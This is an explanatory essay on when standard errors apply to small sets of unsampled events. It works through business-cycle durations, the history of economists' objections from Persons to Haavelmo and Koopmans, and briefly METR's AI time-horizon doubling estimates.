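# Statistical inference from a handful of events: when sampling error applies and when it does not

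## What a standard error measures and what it assumes

A standard error measures how far a result from a sample typically falls from the result for the whole population. Pollsters roughly double it to get a poll's margin of error, and scientists report it beside averages, percentages and trends. Statisticians developed the calculation for cases picked at random from a larger set. Researchers also apply it to events that nobody picked, such as a country's recessions or the AI models that companies have released, but what it measures there is much less clear.

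These two claims have the same form. From 1980 to 2020, the average US recession lasted 9.7 months, give or take 2.5. In 2024 and early 2025, the length of software tasks that the best AI models could complete doubled every four months, give or take one month.

The claim about recessions rests on six events. The National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) is the private body whose committee dates US recessions. Its *US Business Cycle Expansions and Contractions* lists their durations as 6, 16, 8, 8, 18 and 2 months. The standard deviation of these durations, the usual measure of spread around an average, is 6.1 months. Dividing it by the square root of six gives a standard error of 2.5 months.

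The claim about AI comes from METR, a research non-profit. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. METR first estimated the recent pace at one doubling every three to five months, based on six data points, according to *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), who introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, counted seven frontier models in the period and therefore had low confidence in the short trend. The faster pace has held up since. Using a revised set of tasks, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, slightly below the original range.

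The 2.5-month margin would be the typical error if someone had drawn the six recessions at random from a larger stock of recessions, but nobody did. For the AI trend, the meaning of the margin depends on the calculation. Kwa and colleagues gave their longer trend, from 2019 to 2025, a doubling time of 207 days with a 95% interval of 166 to 240. They recomputed the trend 10,000 times on randomly redrawn tasks and attempts, keeping the same models, so the interval describes how the result might change with other tasks. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, also treat the tasks as random draws and the AI systems as fixed. Malo, Yu and Qiu (2026), in *The Customer Is the Builder*, redrew the models and kept the same tasks when they projected the trend forward. A reader who sees only a range of days cannot tell whether the tasks or the models were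 redrawn.

### Drawing households from a list

The calculation is easiest to follow in a case that meets its conditions. Suppose a town has 10,000 households and a housing officer wants to know what share of them rent their home. These 10,000 households are the population, the full set of cases the officer wants to learn about. The officer numbers them and has a computer make a random draw of 100, meaning that every possible set of 100 has the same chance of being picked. The officer visits these 100 households, which are the sample, and finds that 30 of them rent.

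The true share in the town is probably not exactly 30%. The difference between the sample's result and the population's, which arises because the officer visited only some of the households, is the sampling error. The officer cannot know its size for this particular draw without visiting everyone else, but can calculate its typical size. For a share p in a sample of n cases, the standard error is

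√(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.30 × 0.70/100) ≈ 0.046,

or about 4.6 percentage points.

Suppose the officer repeated the survey many times with the same list and the same answer at every address, so that only the selection of 100 households varied. If exactly 3,000 households in the town rent, one draw might find 27 renters and the next 33, and about two draws in three would contain between 26 and 34. The standard error of 4.6 points is the standard deviation of the results across all possible draws.

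A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the 30% estimate, from 21% to 39%. If an officer repeated the draw many times and calculated an interval each time, the intervals would vary, and about 95 in 100 would contain the true share. The 95% is the procedure's success rate over many draws, not the probability that this one interval contains the true share, although people often read it that way.

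The officer could do all this knowing very little about the town, because the probabilities came from the computer's random selection. Survey statisticians call this design-based inference. Elliott and Valliant (2017) point out in *Inference for Nonprobability Samples* that it is unavailable when the sample was not drawn at random. A researcher can still make inferences in that case, but has to base them on a model of how the cases arose or how they entered the sample, instead of on known selection probabilities.

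### When the sample takes up most of the population

The formula above treats the 100 draws as independent, which they would be if the officer could pick the same household twice. Real surveys do not pick the same household twice, so each renter drawn leaves slightly fewer renters for the remaining draws, and the results vary a little less than the formula implies.

The size of the effect follows from one fact, that the total over the whole population cannot vary. Write σ for the standard deviation across the N households and c for the covariance between any two draws. If the officer drew all N, the variance of the total would be Nσ² + N(N − 1)c, and it would have to equal zero, so c = −σ²/(N − 1). Putting that covariance into a sample of n changes the variance of the average from σ²/n to

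(σ²/n) × (N − n)/(N − 1),

which is the form in UBC's *Sampling from Finite Populations*, a university lecture. The standard error therefore shrinks by the square root of (N − n)/(N − 1), a factor that statisticians call the finite population correction. For the town, with a true share of 30%, it works out as follows.

| Households visited | Uncorrected standard error (points) | Correction | Corrected standard error (points) |
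|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.58 | 0.995 | 4.56 |
| 1,000 | 1.45 | 0.949 | 1.37 |
| 5,000 | 0.65 | 0.707 | 0.46 |
| 10,000 | 0.46 | 0 | 0 |

Pollsters ignore the finite population correction in national polls because they sample a tiny fraction of the public, but it matters in small populations. In an exercise from the online textbook publisher Runestone Academy, students draw 100 words from a population of 268. The ordinary formula predicts a standard error of 0.049 for the share of words with a certain feature, while simulated draws give about 0.039, and the correction accounts for the difference.

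The last row of the table is relevant to recessions. An officer who visits all 10,000 households has no sampling error, because there is no other set of 10,000 to draw. The NBER's table likewise contains every US recession from 1980 to 2020. If those six are the population, n equals N, the corrected standard error is zero, and 9.7 months is the population average. Anyone who attaches a margin of 2.5 months must be assuming a larger population. It might be future recessions, or a hypothetical population, an imagined and usually infinite set of cases from which the observed ones are treated as draws.

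### Few cases and no population

Small samples pose a real difficulty, but statisticians have had an answer to it for more than a century. People who object to a margin of error on six recessions often say that six is too few.

A standard error is less reliable in a small sample because it depends on the population's spread, which the researcher usually has to estimate from the same few cases. Six cases can easily fall close together by luck, and the estimated standard error is then too small. In 1908 William Gosset, publishing as "Student", worked out how much to allow for this. *The Probable Error of a Mean* divides the difference between the sample's average and the population's by the sample's standard deviation, and derives how that ratio varies over repeated draws from a normal (bell-shaped) population. The ratio's distribution does not depend on the population's true spread, so the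 researcher does not need to know it. Statisticians now use a rescaled version called Student's t distribution.

The allowance is large when cases are few. According to Student's table, in samples of six the population average lies more than one sample standard deviation from the sample average about 7.5% of the time. The older method, which used the normal curve, gives 1.4%. Student wrote that for extreme deviations the normal curve "gives a false feeling of security". For the six recessions, using Student's distribution raises the multiplier from 1.96 to 2.57 and widens the 95% interval from 4.8–14.6 months to 3.2–16.1 months.

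Student also tested the result by copying the height and left middle finger length of 3,000 criminals onto 3,000 pieces of cardboard, shuffling them thoroughly and drawing them at random. Each run of four cards formed one of 750 samples, and the ratios from those samples closely followed the predicted curve. The measurements were approximately normally distributed, as the theory required. Student warned that the conclusions were "not strictly applicable" to populations known not to be normal, but expected serious errors only if the departure from normality was extreme.

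In that test the population was a pile of cards, and shuffling made the draw random. Six recessions have no pile behind them. Student's distribution corrects for the poor estimate of spread that six cases give. It cannot supply the larger set or the random draw, and a researcher who uses the 3.2–16.1 interval has assumed both. (Student's own paper opens by treating any experiment as one of a population of experiments that someone might perform under the same conditions, which is already an imagined set, though a laboratory can add to it at will.)

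Adding more cases does not solve this problem. The same calculation on all 34 contractions in the NBER's table, which goes back to 1854, gives an average of 17.0 months with a standard error of 2.1. A larger household survey brings the estimate closer to the true share in the population. Adding the earlier recessions, however, moves the average from 9.7 months to 17.0, outside the interval calculated from the latest six, and the added cases come from the economy of the railway age and the Great Depression. Whether 17.0 is the better figure depends on which recessions the question is about, which no standard error formula can determine.

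### Errors that the standard error leaves out

Even a well-drawn sample from a definite population can mislead for reasons the standard error does not account for. Udny Yule warns several times in *An Introduction to the theory of statistics* that a standard error gives no evidence about whether a sample is biased or how large the errors of observation are.

Biased selection produced the best-known failure in polling. Before the 1936 US presidential election, the *Literary Digest* collected 2.3 million replies by post and predicted a landslide for Alf Landon. Franklin Roosevelt won every state except Maine and Vermont. As Elliott and Valliant recount, the replies came mostly from owners of cars and telephones and from the magazine's own subscribers, who were better off than the electorate. If the replies had been a random sample, the standard error would have been about 0.03 percentage points.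 This problem differs from the one with recessions, because American voters were a definite population and the magazine reached an unrepresentative part of it. Another million replies from the same lists would have reduced the calculated standard error without correcting the bias.

Faulty measurement also causes errors that a larger sample does not remove. Suppose that 30% of the town's households rent, but one renting household in ten tells the officer that it owns its home. The survey result will then tend towards 27%, however many households the officer visits. Visiting all 10,000 would reduce the standard error to zero, but the result would still be three percentage points too low. METR's time horizons also depend on measurement, because they are based on how long each task takes a person. In the revised set, METR timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and used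 estimates for the others.

Change over time can also make the standard error itself too small. Dividing by the square root of n assumes that cases are independent, but successive cases often resemble each other. Student had noticed this in routine laboratory work. When chemists estimated the spread of their results from duplicate experiments, the figure was "nearly always too low", because conditions drifted slowly and successive experiments shared them. Drift can also make an average out of date. US economic contractions averaged 21.6 months between 1854 and 1919 and 10.3 months between 1945 and 2020. An economist in 1919 could have calculated a standard error from every contraction on record, but it would not have measured how far the later average would fall.

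## The case against treating business cycles as a sample

In a business cycle, activity across a whole economy rises to a peak and then falls to a trough. Economists measure the cycle from trough to trough or from peak to peak. NBER's *Business Cycle Dating Procedure* defines a peak as the month in which a range of indicators, such as employment, real income and industrial production, reach their highest level before a significant decline. The months from peak to trough are a recession, and the months from trough to peak are an expansion.

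The NBER table for the United States contains only 34 complete trough-to-trough cycles between December 1854 and April 2020, and 12 of these began after the Second World War. The shortest lasted 28 months and the longest, which ended in April 2020, lasted 130. The NBER has announced no peak since then, so the 35th cycle is incomplete. *Business Cycle Indicators for October* (2026), a post on the economics blog Econbrowser, put annualized output growth in the third quarter of 2026 at 4.2%, although consumption had been flat for two months. The NBER's committee has taken 4 to 21 months to announce a turning point, so a peak can occur well before it is added to the table.

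The count also depends on judgement. The committee treated the downturns of 1980 and 1981–82 as two recessions, partly because the main indicators had recovered strongly in between, and it applies no fixed formula to such decisions. If it had merged them, the table would hold 33 cycles, and there would be five recessions since 1980 averaging 14 months, instead of six averaging 9.7 months. That difference of 4.3 months is larger than the standard error of 2.5 months.

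### The objection in four premises

Most American economists of the 1920s and 1930s chose not to use the formula for a standard error, although it was in their textbooks. Biddle (2017) reconstructs their reasons in *Statistical Inference in Economics, 1920–1965*. They were arguing about economic time series in general, such as monthly prices or yearly output, but a list of past cycles is a short series of the same kind. What follows applies their argument to cycles and uses their word "universe" for a population.

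1. A standard error describes how results vary over repeated random draws from a defined universe.
2. Nobody drew the past cycles from such a universe.
3. Successive cycles depend on one another.
4. The forecaster knows of ways in which the coming period differs from the period observed.

Therefore a standard error calculated from past cycles does not measure uncertainty about the next one.

Business cycles are not drawn from a universe, and that alone is enough to reject treating them as a sample. Even if they were draws, they depend on one another, so the usual formula for sampling error would give the wrong figure. And even a correct figure for the old period may not apply to the new one. Anyone defending the calculation has to answer all three objections.

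### Is there a universe?

Warren Persons, an economist known for his analysis of time series, argued in his 1923 presidential address to the American Statistical Association (published in 1924) that a time series was a random sample only in an "unreal, hypothetical sense". He drew much of the address from John Maynard Keynes's *Treatise on Probability* (1921). Leading statistical theorists had mostly rejected Keynes's view of inference, but Persons passed it on to economists. Biddle finds the same position in each of four statistics textbooks for economists published in 1924 and 1925. Most advanced economics students in the United States learned statistics from one of these books until at least the 1940s.

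Frederick Mills, who wrote the most prominent of the four books, was the NBER's in-house authority on statistical theory for more than a decade. He derived the formulas for probable errors (an older measure, about two-thirds the size of a standard error) and explained what they were for, then warned students that economic data "rarely, if ever" met the necessary conditions. In the 1938 edition he softened this to "rarely" and allowed that the measures kept some value when the data fell slightly short of those conditions, but he also added new warnings about time series.

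Henry Schultz of the University of Chicago, the leading American authority on estimating demand curves, also wrote in a 1938 book that time series were not samples of a definable universe in any reasonable sense. A standard error from such a series therefore did not give the probability that the true value lay within certain limits, though Schultz was willing to treat it as one measure of how well a curve fitted the data.

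In a 1928 report on research methods, the agricultural economist Elmer Working argued that the universe a sample represents is seldom the one the economist wants to know about. This applies even to random samples. A random sample of this year's farms, for example, represents this year's farms, while the economist usually wants to know about next year's. Agricultural economists often collected their own samples, so they were better placed than most other economists to draw them properly, but the report said that most samples in their field were not random.

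Oskar Anderson, a statistician at the commercial college in Varna, Bulgaria, defended the use of probability. In a speech in February 1930, Persons had listed him among the "fundamentalists", who cared more for mathematics than for its premises, and Keynes among the "skeptics". In *Theory of Probability and Economic Research*, Anderson (1930) replied that economists could not avoid sampling. A price index uses some of the goods sold in a period to represent all of them, which Anderson compared to drawing ballots from a box. Crop statistics likewise come from only some farms. He also wanted forecasters to publish margins of error, such as a price of $1.00 a bushel give or take 60 cents.

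Anderson was right about price indexes, where the full list of goods exists and the statistician observes part of it. The same reasoning does not apply to business cycles. A sample of prices from 1929 can show what happened to all prices that year, but there is no larger population from which 1929 itself was drawn.

The second premise is almost impossible to deny as a statement about history. The first premise is the better target, because it assumes that a standard error must refer to a literal draw from a population. Trygve Haavelmo challenged that assumption in 1944, when he proposed treating a time series as the output of a mechanism that could have produced other data.

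### Do successive cycles depend on one another?

Persons and Schultz objected that the items in a time series are not independent. This is plainly true of monthly data, because employment in May is close to employment in April. This dependence makes the usual standard error too small.

Whole cycles are further apart, and the NBER's figures show much weaker dependence between them. The 34 cycles average 58.4 months, with a standard error of 5.0 months if they are independent. The correlation between the length of one cycle and the length of the next is about 0.26. If that dependence fades at a constant rate from cycle to cycle, it multiplies the standard error by roughly

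√((1 + 0.26)/(1 − 0.26)) ≈ 1.3,

which raises it to about 6.5 months. The correction is worth making, but it hardly ruins the calculation. Econometricians of the 1940s dealt with dependence in much this way: they estimated a simple model of it and adjusted for the result.

Schultz would probably not have accepted the adjustment. He wrote that items in a time series come in "rises and falls which do not repeat one another exactly", and Biddle takes this to mean that no simple model could capture the dependence. The cycle lengths give Schultz some support. The correlation is close to zero without the four cycles since 1982, which were unusually long, at 100, 128, 91 and 130 months. The pattern looks more like the result of a change in the economy some time after 1982 than of each cycle influencing the next, and a correction for dependence would not have predicted such a change.

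### Does the next cycle resemble the past ones?

Keynes argued in the *Treatise* that anyone who generalises from statistics is reasoning by analogy, so the circumstances that produced the data must resemble those of the new case. Judging that resemblance takes knowledge from outside the sample, which the standard error formula does not include. He wrote that applying the formula to data without asking where they came from could only lead to "error and delusion".

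Persons turned this into an objection to forecasting. Using a standard error for a forecast treats the coming period as one more random draw from the same universe, but a forecaster usually knows something that sets that period apart. When Persons spoke in 1923, 15 of the 17 US cycles completed since 1854 had run almost entirely before the Federal Reserve, the country's central bank, opened in November 1914. The standard error would have been the same whether or not an economist thought the new bank was important.

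Schultz objected that the universe of a time series does not "stay put". Working had complained in 1930 that economists kept overlooking the problem, although others had repeatedly pointed out that sampling theory gives no reason to expect past relationships to continue.

The cycles since 1982 show how large the resulting error can be. By November 1982 the NBER's list held 30 complete cycles, with an average of 51 months and a standard error of 3.9. That margin applies to the average. A single new cycle can fall well away from the average even if nothing has changed, so a forecast of one cycle needs the wider margin

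2.05 × s × √(1 + 1/n),

where s is the standard deviation of past lengths (21.6 months), n is 30, and 2.05 is the multiplier from Student's distribution. This gives a range of 6 to 96 months, which a forecaster would expect to contain the next cycle 95% of the time. Three of the next four cycles lasted longer than 96 months. The forecaster's mistake would have been to assume that the later cycles came from the same universe as the earlier ones.

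A defender can reply that the fourth premise refers to differences the forecaster knows about, and that an economist in 1982 may not have known that cycles were about to lengthen. That is fair, but it makes the forecaster's position worse, since nobody can adjust for a change they have not noticed. A defender can also reply that the premise undermines every inference from the past to the future, including the informal ones that Keynes and Persons preferred. This is also true, so the premise is no reason to prefer informal judgement in general. It is still a reason not to read a standard error as the whole of the uncertainty, and it is the strongest of the four premises for that purpose. Neither redefining the universe nor correcting for dependence answers it. In Biddle's account, the econometricians who followed Haavelmo offered little in response.

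### Mills tests the length of cycles

In 1926, two years after warning students about probable errors, Mills applied the same theory to business cycles. He hypothesised that cycles are long when a country begins to industrialise, shorten while its economy changes quickly, and lengthen again as the change slows. His data came from Willard Thorp, a colleague at the NBER, who had compiled yearly accounts of business conditions in 17 countries, starting in 1793 for England. Mills took 166 cycles from these accounts and grouped them by stage of development.

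| Stage | Cycles | Average length (years) | Standard deviation (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early industrialisation | 51 | 5.86 | 2.41 |
| Rapid transition | 77 | 4.09 | 1.88 |
| Relative stability | 38 | 6.39 | 2.42 |

The early and rapid stages differ by 1.77 years on average. The standard error of the difference is √(2.41²/51 + 1.88²/77), or about 0.40 years, so the gap is more than four standard errors. Mills calculated that sampling fluctuations would produce a gap this large about once in 50,000 trials, and one as large as the gap between the rapid and stable stages once in a million.

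Mills's test was more consistent with his textbook than it might seem. Biddle notes that Mills was careful to say he was testing only whether the differences could come from "sampling fluctuation alone". He supposed that all the cycles came from one universe and calculated how often random draws would then give averages so far apart. They almost never would, which agrees with the doubters' belief that the universe had changed. Schultz used standard errors in a similarly limited way, to judge whether his estimated demand curves were close enough to economic theory to confirm it. Neither use requires assuming that the next case is a random draw.

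The odds deserve less trust because they were calculated as if the 166 cycles were independent. Business in different countries often rose and fell together, especially after 1873. One cycle that began that year appears separately in the records of the United States, England and Austria, and Mills put the English and Austrian ones in the same group. If this overlap left the data with only as much information as a quarter as many independent cycles, the standard errors would double, and one in 50,000 would become about one in 35.

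Mills also had to decide when each stage began and ended. He had England leaving the rapid stage in 1831, while the United States entered it in 1822 and was still there a century later. Within that American stage, cycles averaged 3.5 years up to 1860, 5.5 from 1860 to 1888 and 3.2 from then until 1923. Another economist might reasonably have split the stage, which would have changed the averages and the odds. The test is good evidence that cycle lengths varied from one time and place to another, but much weaker evidence for Mills's explanation of why.

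### Keynes and Tinbergen on the uniformity of the past

Keynes returned to the subject in 1939, when the Dutch economist Jan Tinbergen published a statistical study of business cycles for the League of Nations. Tinbergen used regression, which estimates how strongly each of several factors, such as profits and interest rates, has affected an outcome such as investment. Keynes (1939) raised many objections in *Official Papers*, a section of the *Economic Journal*. The one he called most important was that the method requires the environment, apart from the factors in the equations, to be "uniform and homogeneous over a period of time". He saw little sign that a complex economy met this condition.

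Keynes complained that Tinbergen had treated about forty years of pre-war data as a single block. He asked whether separate estimates for each decade would have differed widely from those for the whole period. Similar results would give some ground for projecting them forward, although Keynes added that nobody could be sure the conditions would last. He also saw a difficulty with factors that had barely changed. Tinbergen had found that interest rates had very little effect on investment, but the rates had varied little over the period, so the data may reveal nothing about the effect of a sharp change.

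Tinbergen (1940), in *On a Method of Statistical Business-Cycle Research. A Reply*, pointed to the pages where he had in fact divided the data into sub-periods. He argued that the measured past reactions of people and firms could support conclusions about the near future if there was no reason to think they would soon react differently. If the structure of the economy did change, an economist could often "localise" the change by working out which relationships it affected and keeping the rest. A new tariff, for example, changes the supply of certain imports but not how demand for them responds to prices. Tinbergen also said that he was less interested in forecasting than in comparing policies, for example by working out what would happen to the cycle if the government invested more in slumps and less in booms.

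Keynes (1940), in *On a Method of Statistical Business-Cycle Research. A Comment*, made seven further points and still called the method "statistical alchemy", but he did not return to the sub-periods. Tinbergen had the better argument on that narrow question. The two men were closer than their tone suggests on the larger question of whether the estimates apply to the future. Both accepted that they do so only as far as the relationships hold, but Tinbergen thought economists could usually tell which relationships would hold, and Keynes doubted it.

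To work out which economic relationship a change will affect, an economist needs the outside knowledge that Keynes asked for in 1921. For example, an economist has to know how tariffs work to predict that one will change supply and leave demand alone, because this can't be learned from the data in advance. This is practical when the change is a law with a known date. But American business cycles lengthened after 1982 without any announcement, and an economist at the time would not have known which relationship to adjust.

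## The reply that data are draws from a mechanism

The economists who rejected standard errors in the 1920s did so because there was no larger set of cycles from which someone had drawn the observed ones. The most influential reply is that economists do not need such a set, because the data come from a mechanism that produced these figures and could have produced others. On this view, a standard error describes how much the figures would vary if the mechanism ran again under the same conditions.

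The British statistician Ronald Fisher (1922) had already supplied part of this idea. He treated data as a random sample from a hypothetical population, which contains every result that the same conditions could produce. If someone throws a die 60 times, the population is the endless series of throws they could have made. The statistician has to choose a mathematical form for the population, such as a bell-shaped curve with an unknown average, a step Fisher called specification.

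Fisher could have agreed with Persons that a time series is a random sample only in a hypothetical sense, but he could have denied that this was an objection. Statisticians usually applied Fisher's idea, though, by treating each observation as an independent draw from one population. That suits throws of a die much better than it suits economic data, in which each value depends on the one before.

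### A whole series as one draw

The Norwegian economist Trygve Haavelmo removed the need for independent draws in *The Probability Approach in Econometrics* (1944). He agreed with the doubters that a standard error means nothing without a probability model, except perhaps as a description of the data. Economists had been calculating standard errors while treating an explicit model as "a crime in economic research". Haavelmo thought they should keep calculating standard errors and state the model they were using.

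Suppose, for example, that someone tosses a coin 600 times. A statistician can describe the result as 600 draws from a population of tosses, or as a single draw from the population of all possible sequences of 600 heads and tails. A joint probability law gives each sequence a probability.

A single draw, here one sequence of 600 coin tosses, would reveal almost nothing if any law were possible. Each toss might have its own probability of heads, leaving the statistician with one observation on each of 600 unknown numbers. The draw becomes informative once the statistician restricts the possible laws. If every toss has the same probability of heads and no toss affects another, the law has only one unknown number, and the statistician can estimate it from the 600 tosses with a standard error of about two percentage points.

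The law can also include dependence between tosses. If the chance of heads is different after a head than after a tail, there are two unknown chances, and the sequence contains 599 pairs of successive tosses from which to estimate them. Haavelmo described economic series in the same way. He treated the n values of a series as one observation of n variables that follow a joint law, whose existence "may be purely hypothetical". The values need not be independent or all follow the same distribution.

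Haavelmo noted that anyone can say that any data come from a mechanism without fear of contradiction, because some law will always fit. The claim therefore has very little content until the economist adds restrictions, such as a fixed relationship between each month and the next. Haavelmo took as an axiom that every set of observable variables has one true but unknown law, so that inference means gathering information about that law.

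This also explains how a complete count can be a sample. Haavelmo pointed out that households with the same income and facing the same prices buy different amounts of a good. If their decisions are partly random, the population consists of possible decisions, and all the decisions households actually make in a year are one sample from it.

The housing officer who visits all 10,000 households in a town therefore has two possible standard errors. The officer knows exactly what share of the town rents, so the standard error of that share is zero. But if conditions in the town gave each household an independent 30% chance of renting, the full count estimates that chance with a standard error of 0.46 percentage points. Likewise, the six recessions since 1980 lasted exactly 9.7 months on average, but the margin of 2.5 months can apply when that figure is used to estimate the average length the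 economy tends to produce. Sociologists have used hypothetical populations in a similar way.

Repetition is still hard to define here, because nobody can rerun the American economy from 1980. Haavelmo conceded that a frequency over repeated trials was rather artificial for economic time series, and allowed economists to read a probability as a degree of confidence instead. His test was whether people who proceeded as if probabilities existed could make statements that were correct for practical purposes. That test is reasonable, but it is demanding for a recession forecast, because new recessions come only every several years.

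### What the reply answers and what it leaves

Haavelmo argued that a standard error can describe repeated output from a mechanism and need not describe repeated draws from a defined universe. Nobody drew the past cycles from a universe, but on this view that is not an objection to the calculation. Dependence between successive cycles is not an objection either, because it becomes part of what the economist estimates.

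This reply does not answer the objection that the coming period may differ from the past. Haavelmo stated the problem more exactly than the doubters had. To forecast, an economist needs the joint probability law of the past and future values, but can learn only about the law of the past values. The forecast is possible only if that law completely determines the joint law. Haavelmo wrote that there must be "a certain persistence in the type of mechanism". An economist who assumed such persistence in 1982 would have been badly wrong about the length of the next four cycles.

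The economist must also not leave out an important cause. Haavelmo distinguished a factor's potential influence, which is how much the outcome would change if the factor changed, from its factual influence, which is how much of the variation in a particular data set it accounts for. A factor with a large potential influence can have no factual influence if it does not vary. Keynes suspected this of interest rates in Tinbergen's data. In a clearer case, an economist who fitted a model to American output from 1980 to 2019 would have found no use for a variable measuring pandemic lockdowns, and the model would have missed the cause of the 2020 recession.

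Haavelmo compared this with a driver who tests a car on a flat, dry road. The driver can measure accurately how the car's top speed depends on the position of the accelerator. That relationship is good enough for driving on that road, but it breaks down as soon as some part of the engine changes. The laws of friction and thermodynamics still hold, so Haavelmo called them more autonomous. Economists should look for such relationships, like how households respond to prices, and build the mechanism from them.

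This is good advice, but a standard error does not help anyone follow it. Two models can fit the same data equally well but differ in which relationships would still hold if conditions changed. Choosing between them is, in Haavelmo's words, a problem of "actually knowing something about real phenomena".

### Burns and Mitchell look for changes between cycles

Arthur Burns and Wesley Mitchell of the NBER took a very different approach in *Measuring Business Cycles* (1946), published two years after Haavelmo's study. They dated the cycles in many economic series, measured each cycle's length and size, and averaged the results, with very little theory about what caused the cycles. In the chapter *Role of Averages in the Analysis*, they acknowledged that such averages would mislead if cycles had changed greatly over time.

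They checked this on seven American series: pig iron production, orders for railway freight cars, railway share prices, railway bond yields, the number of shares traded, the interest rate on call loans (which lenders can recall at any time) and bank clearings adjusted for prices. The records began between 1857 and 1877 and the analysis ran to about 1933, so each series had between 15 and 23 cycles.

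The main test in *Secular and Discontinuous Changes in Cyclical Behavior* (1946) splits each series into three periods and asks whether the periods differ by more than chance would explain. The 15 cycles in pig iron production, for example, form three groups of five, with average lengths of 43, 44 and 44 months. If nothing had changed, the differences between the groups and the differences within them would both come from the same random variation, so each would provide an estimate of "the variability of the universe of cycles". The ratio of the first estimate to the second, called F, should then be close to 1. With groups of this size, F would exceed 3.88 by chance only one time in twenty, and for the length of pig iron cycles it was 0.01.

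Burns and Mitchell calculated 189 of these ratios, covering the length, size, timing and shape of cycles. Nine exceeded the one-in-twenty threshold, about as many as chance alone would produce. They concluded that any long-run changes had generally been slight, so averages over many cycles were a fair first approximation.

They were cautious about the test, warning that cycle measurements were often not normally distributed and probably not independent, although closer to independent than the original monthly data. They also believed that the swings in call money rates really had changed. Two of the nine large ratios supported this, as did knowledge from outside the data that the Federal Reserve had made it easier for banks to obtain reserves under pressure.

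The test could also miss quite large changes. The pig iron cycles lasted from 26 to 72 months and typically differed from their group's average by about 13 months. With so much variation, F would have reached the threshold only if the last five cycles had averaged about 20 months longer than the first ten. The test would usually have missed a lengthening of 10 months, or nearly a quarter. The results are therefore good evidence against a dramatic change in these series before 1933, but weak evidence that the cycles stayed the same.

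Burns and Mitchell had a more positive result in *Stable and Irregular Features of Cyclical Behavior* (1946). They ranked the seven series by the size of their swings in each of the 15 business cycles from 1879 to 1933. Bond yields had the smallest swing in 13 of the 15, while call money rates and freight car orders usually had the largest. Random rankings would produce differences this consistent less than one time in a million. Fifteen cycles were plenty to show this because the pattern was nearly the same each time. Cycle lengths were much more erratic, so the same 15 cycles provide far less evidence about them.

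### Koopmans and Vining on counting cycles

The econometrician Tjalling Koopmans (1947) reviewed the book at length in *Measurement Without Theory*. He compared Burns and Mitchell to the astronomer Johannes Kepler, who described how the planets move before Isaac Newton explained why. Koopmans respected their work but thought economists should not separate description from explanation. Economists already knew something about why people and firms behave as they do, but Burns and Mitchell had studied the economy as if its movements were "the eruptions of a mysterious volcano".

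The statistical part of the criticism is that a researcher who reduces a long monthly record to a short list of cycle lengths can no longer separate the shocks that produced them. In the models that Koopmans favoured, equations link this month's output, investment and prices to earlier values, and small random shocks disturb each equation. The effects of the shocks accumulate, so each cycle's length is the combined result of many shocks, and a short cycle can be followed by a very long one even if the equations never change.

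Koopmans concluded that cycle measurements waste "an unknown but probably considerable amount of information" in the original data. Using these measurements also weakened the tests for change. A researcher using the monthly figures could account for wars and policy changes, whose dates are known, and look for changes in what remained.

Critics usually objected that monthly values depend too heavily on one another for statistical tests. Koopmans replied that the equations might account for all of this dependence, leaving the shocks independent, and that economists could check this by examining the part of the data the equations failed to explain. If the shocks also depended on one another, the problem would be harder mathematically but still soluble in principle.

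However, Koopmans admitted that extracting the extra information requires assumptions about how the economy works. The results are only as good as those assumptions, which the same data often cannot test. Koopmans still considered the approach worthwhile, because the conclusions would be richer, more definite and more useful to policymakers.

Rutledge Vining defended Burns and Mitchell in the same journal in 1949. He argued that the methods Koopmans recommended were for testing and estimating hypotheses economists already had, whereas Burns and Mitchell were still looking for hypotheses. A procedure can estimate a given model efficiently and still be of little use for discovering a better one. Vining also questioned whether explanations had to start from individual decisions, since an economy as a whole might have regularities that nobody could deduce from its members. He also thought the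 available economic theory was too thin to justify such elaborate estimation.

Vining was right that a precise estimate has little value if the model is wrong, and in the 1940s few economic models had predicted anything well. But Burns and Mitchell relied on a model too. Their F test treated cycles as independent draws from a normal distribution, which is a cruder model than the one Koopmans proposed. Their approach is easier to defend as a description of the past than as a way to calculate probabilities.

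### What 600 months can show

A simple example shows where each side has the advantage. Suppose an economist has 600 monthly values of the unemployment rate, or 50 years of data, and each value has a correlation of 0.98 with the one before. A standard model for such a series is

xₜ − μ = ρ(xₜ₋₁ − μ) + eₜ,

where xₜ is this month's rate, μ is the long-run average, ρ is the correlation of 0.98 and eₜ is a new random shock. Each month, unemployment keeps 98% of its distance from the average and receives a fresh shock.

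The 600 months say surprisingly little about the long-run average. Under this model, values k months apart have a correlation of ρᵏ. Adding up these correlations multiplies the variance of the average by approximately

1 + 2(ρ + ρ² + ρ³ + …) = (1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ),

which is 99 when ρ is 0.98. The effective number of observations, meaning the number of independent values that would give the same precision, is therefore

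n(1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ) = 600 × 0.02/1.98 ≈ 6.

If unemployment has a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, the usual formula gives its average a standard error of 0.08 points, but the correct figure is about 0.8. Fifty years also contains only about ten business cycles of average length, so counting months instead of cycles does not provide much more evidence about the long run.

The data say much more about how one month relates to the next. The approximate standard error of the correlation itself is

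√((1 − ρ²)/n) = √(0.0396/600) ≈ 0.008.

The model can also forecast next month's unemployment with a typical error of about 0.4 points. Koopmans said that reducing the data to a list of cycles discards this sort of information.

Even an estimate this precise can leave an economist unsure whether a bad recession would raise unemployment for two years or for a decade. Two standard errors either side of 0.98 gives a range for the correlation from about 0.964 to 0.996. At 0.98, half the effect of a shock fades in 34 months. At the lower end it takes 19 months, and at the upper end about 14 years.

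The approximations also get worse as the correlation approaches 1. The formula for the effective number assumes that the series is long compared with the time shocks take to fade. The table compares the formula with an exact calculation for 600 months.

| Correlation between successive months | Effective number, by the formula | Effective number, exact |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 600 | 600 |
| 0.5 | 200 | 200 |
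| 0.9 | 31.6 | 32.1 |
| 0.98 | 6.1 | 6.6 |
| 0.998 | 0.6 | 1.4 |

In the last row, the formula counts 50 years of data as less than one observation, which makes no sense. The standard error of the correlation also becomes unreliable, because estimates of a correlation near 1 tend to be too low and are not spread symmetrically around the true value.

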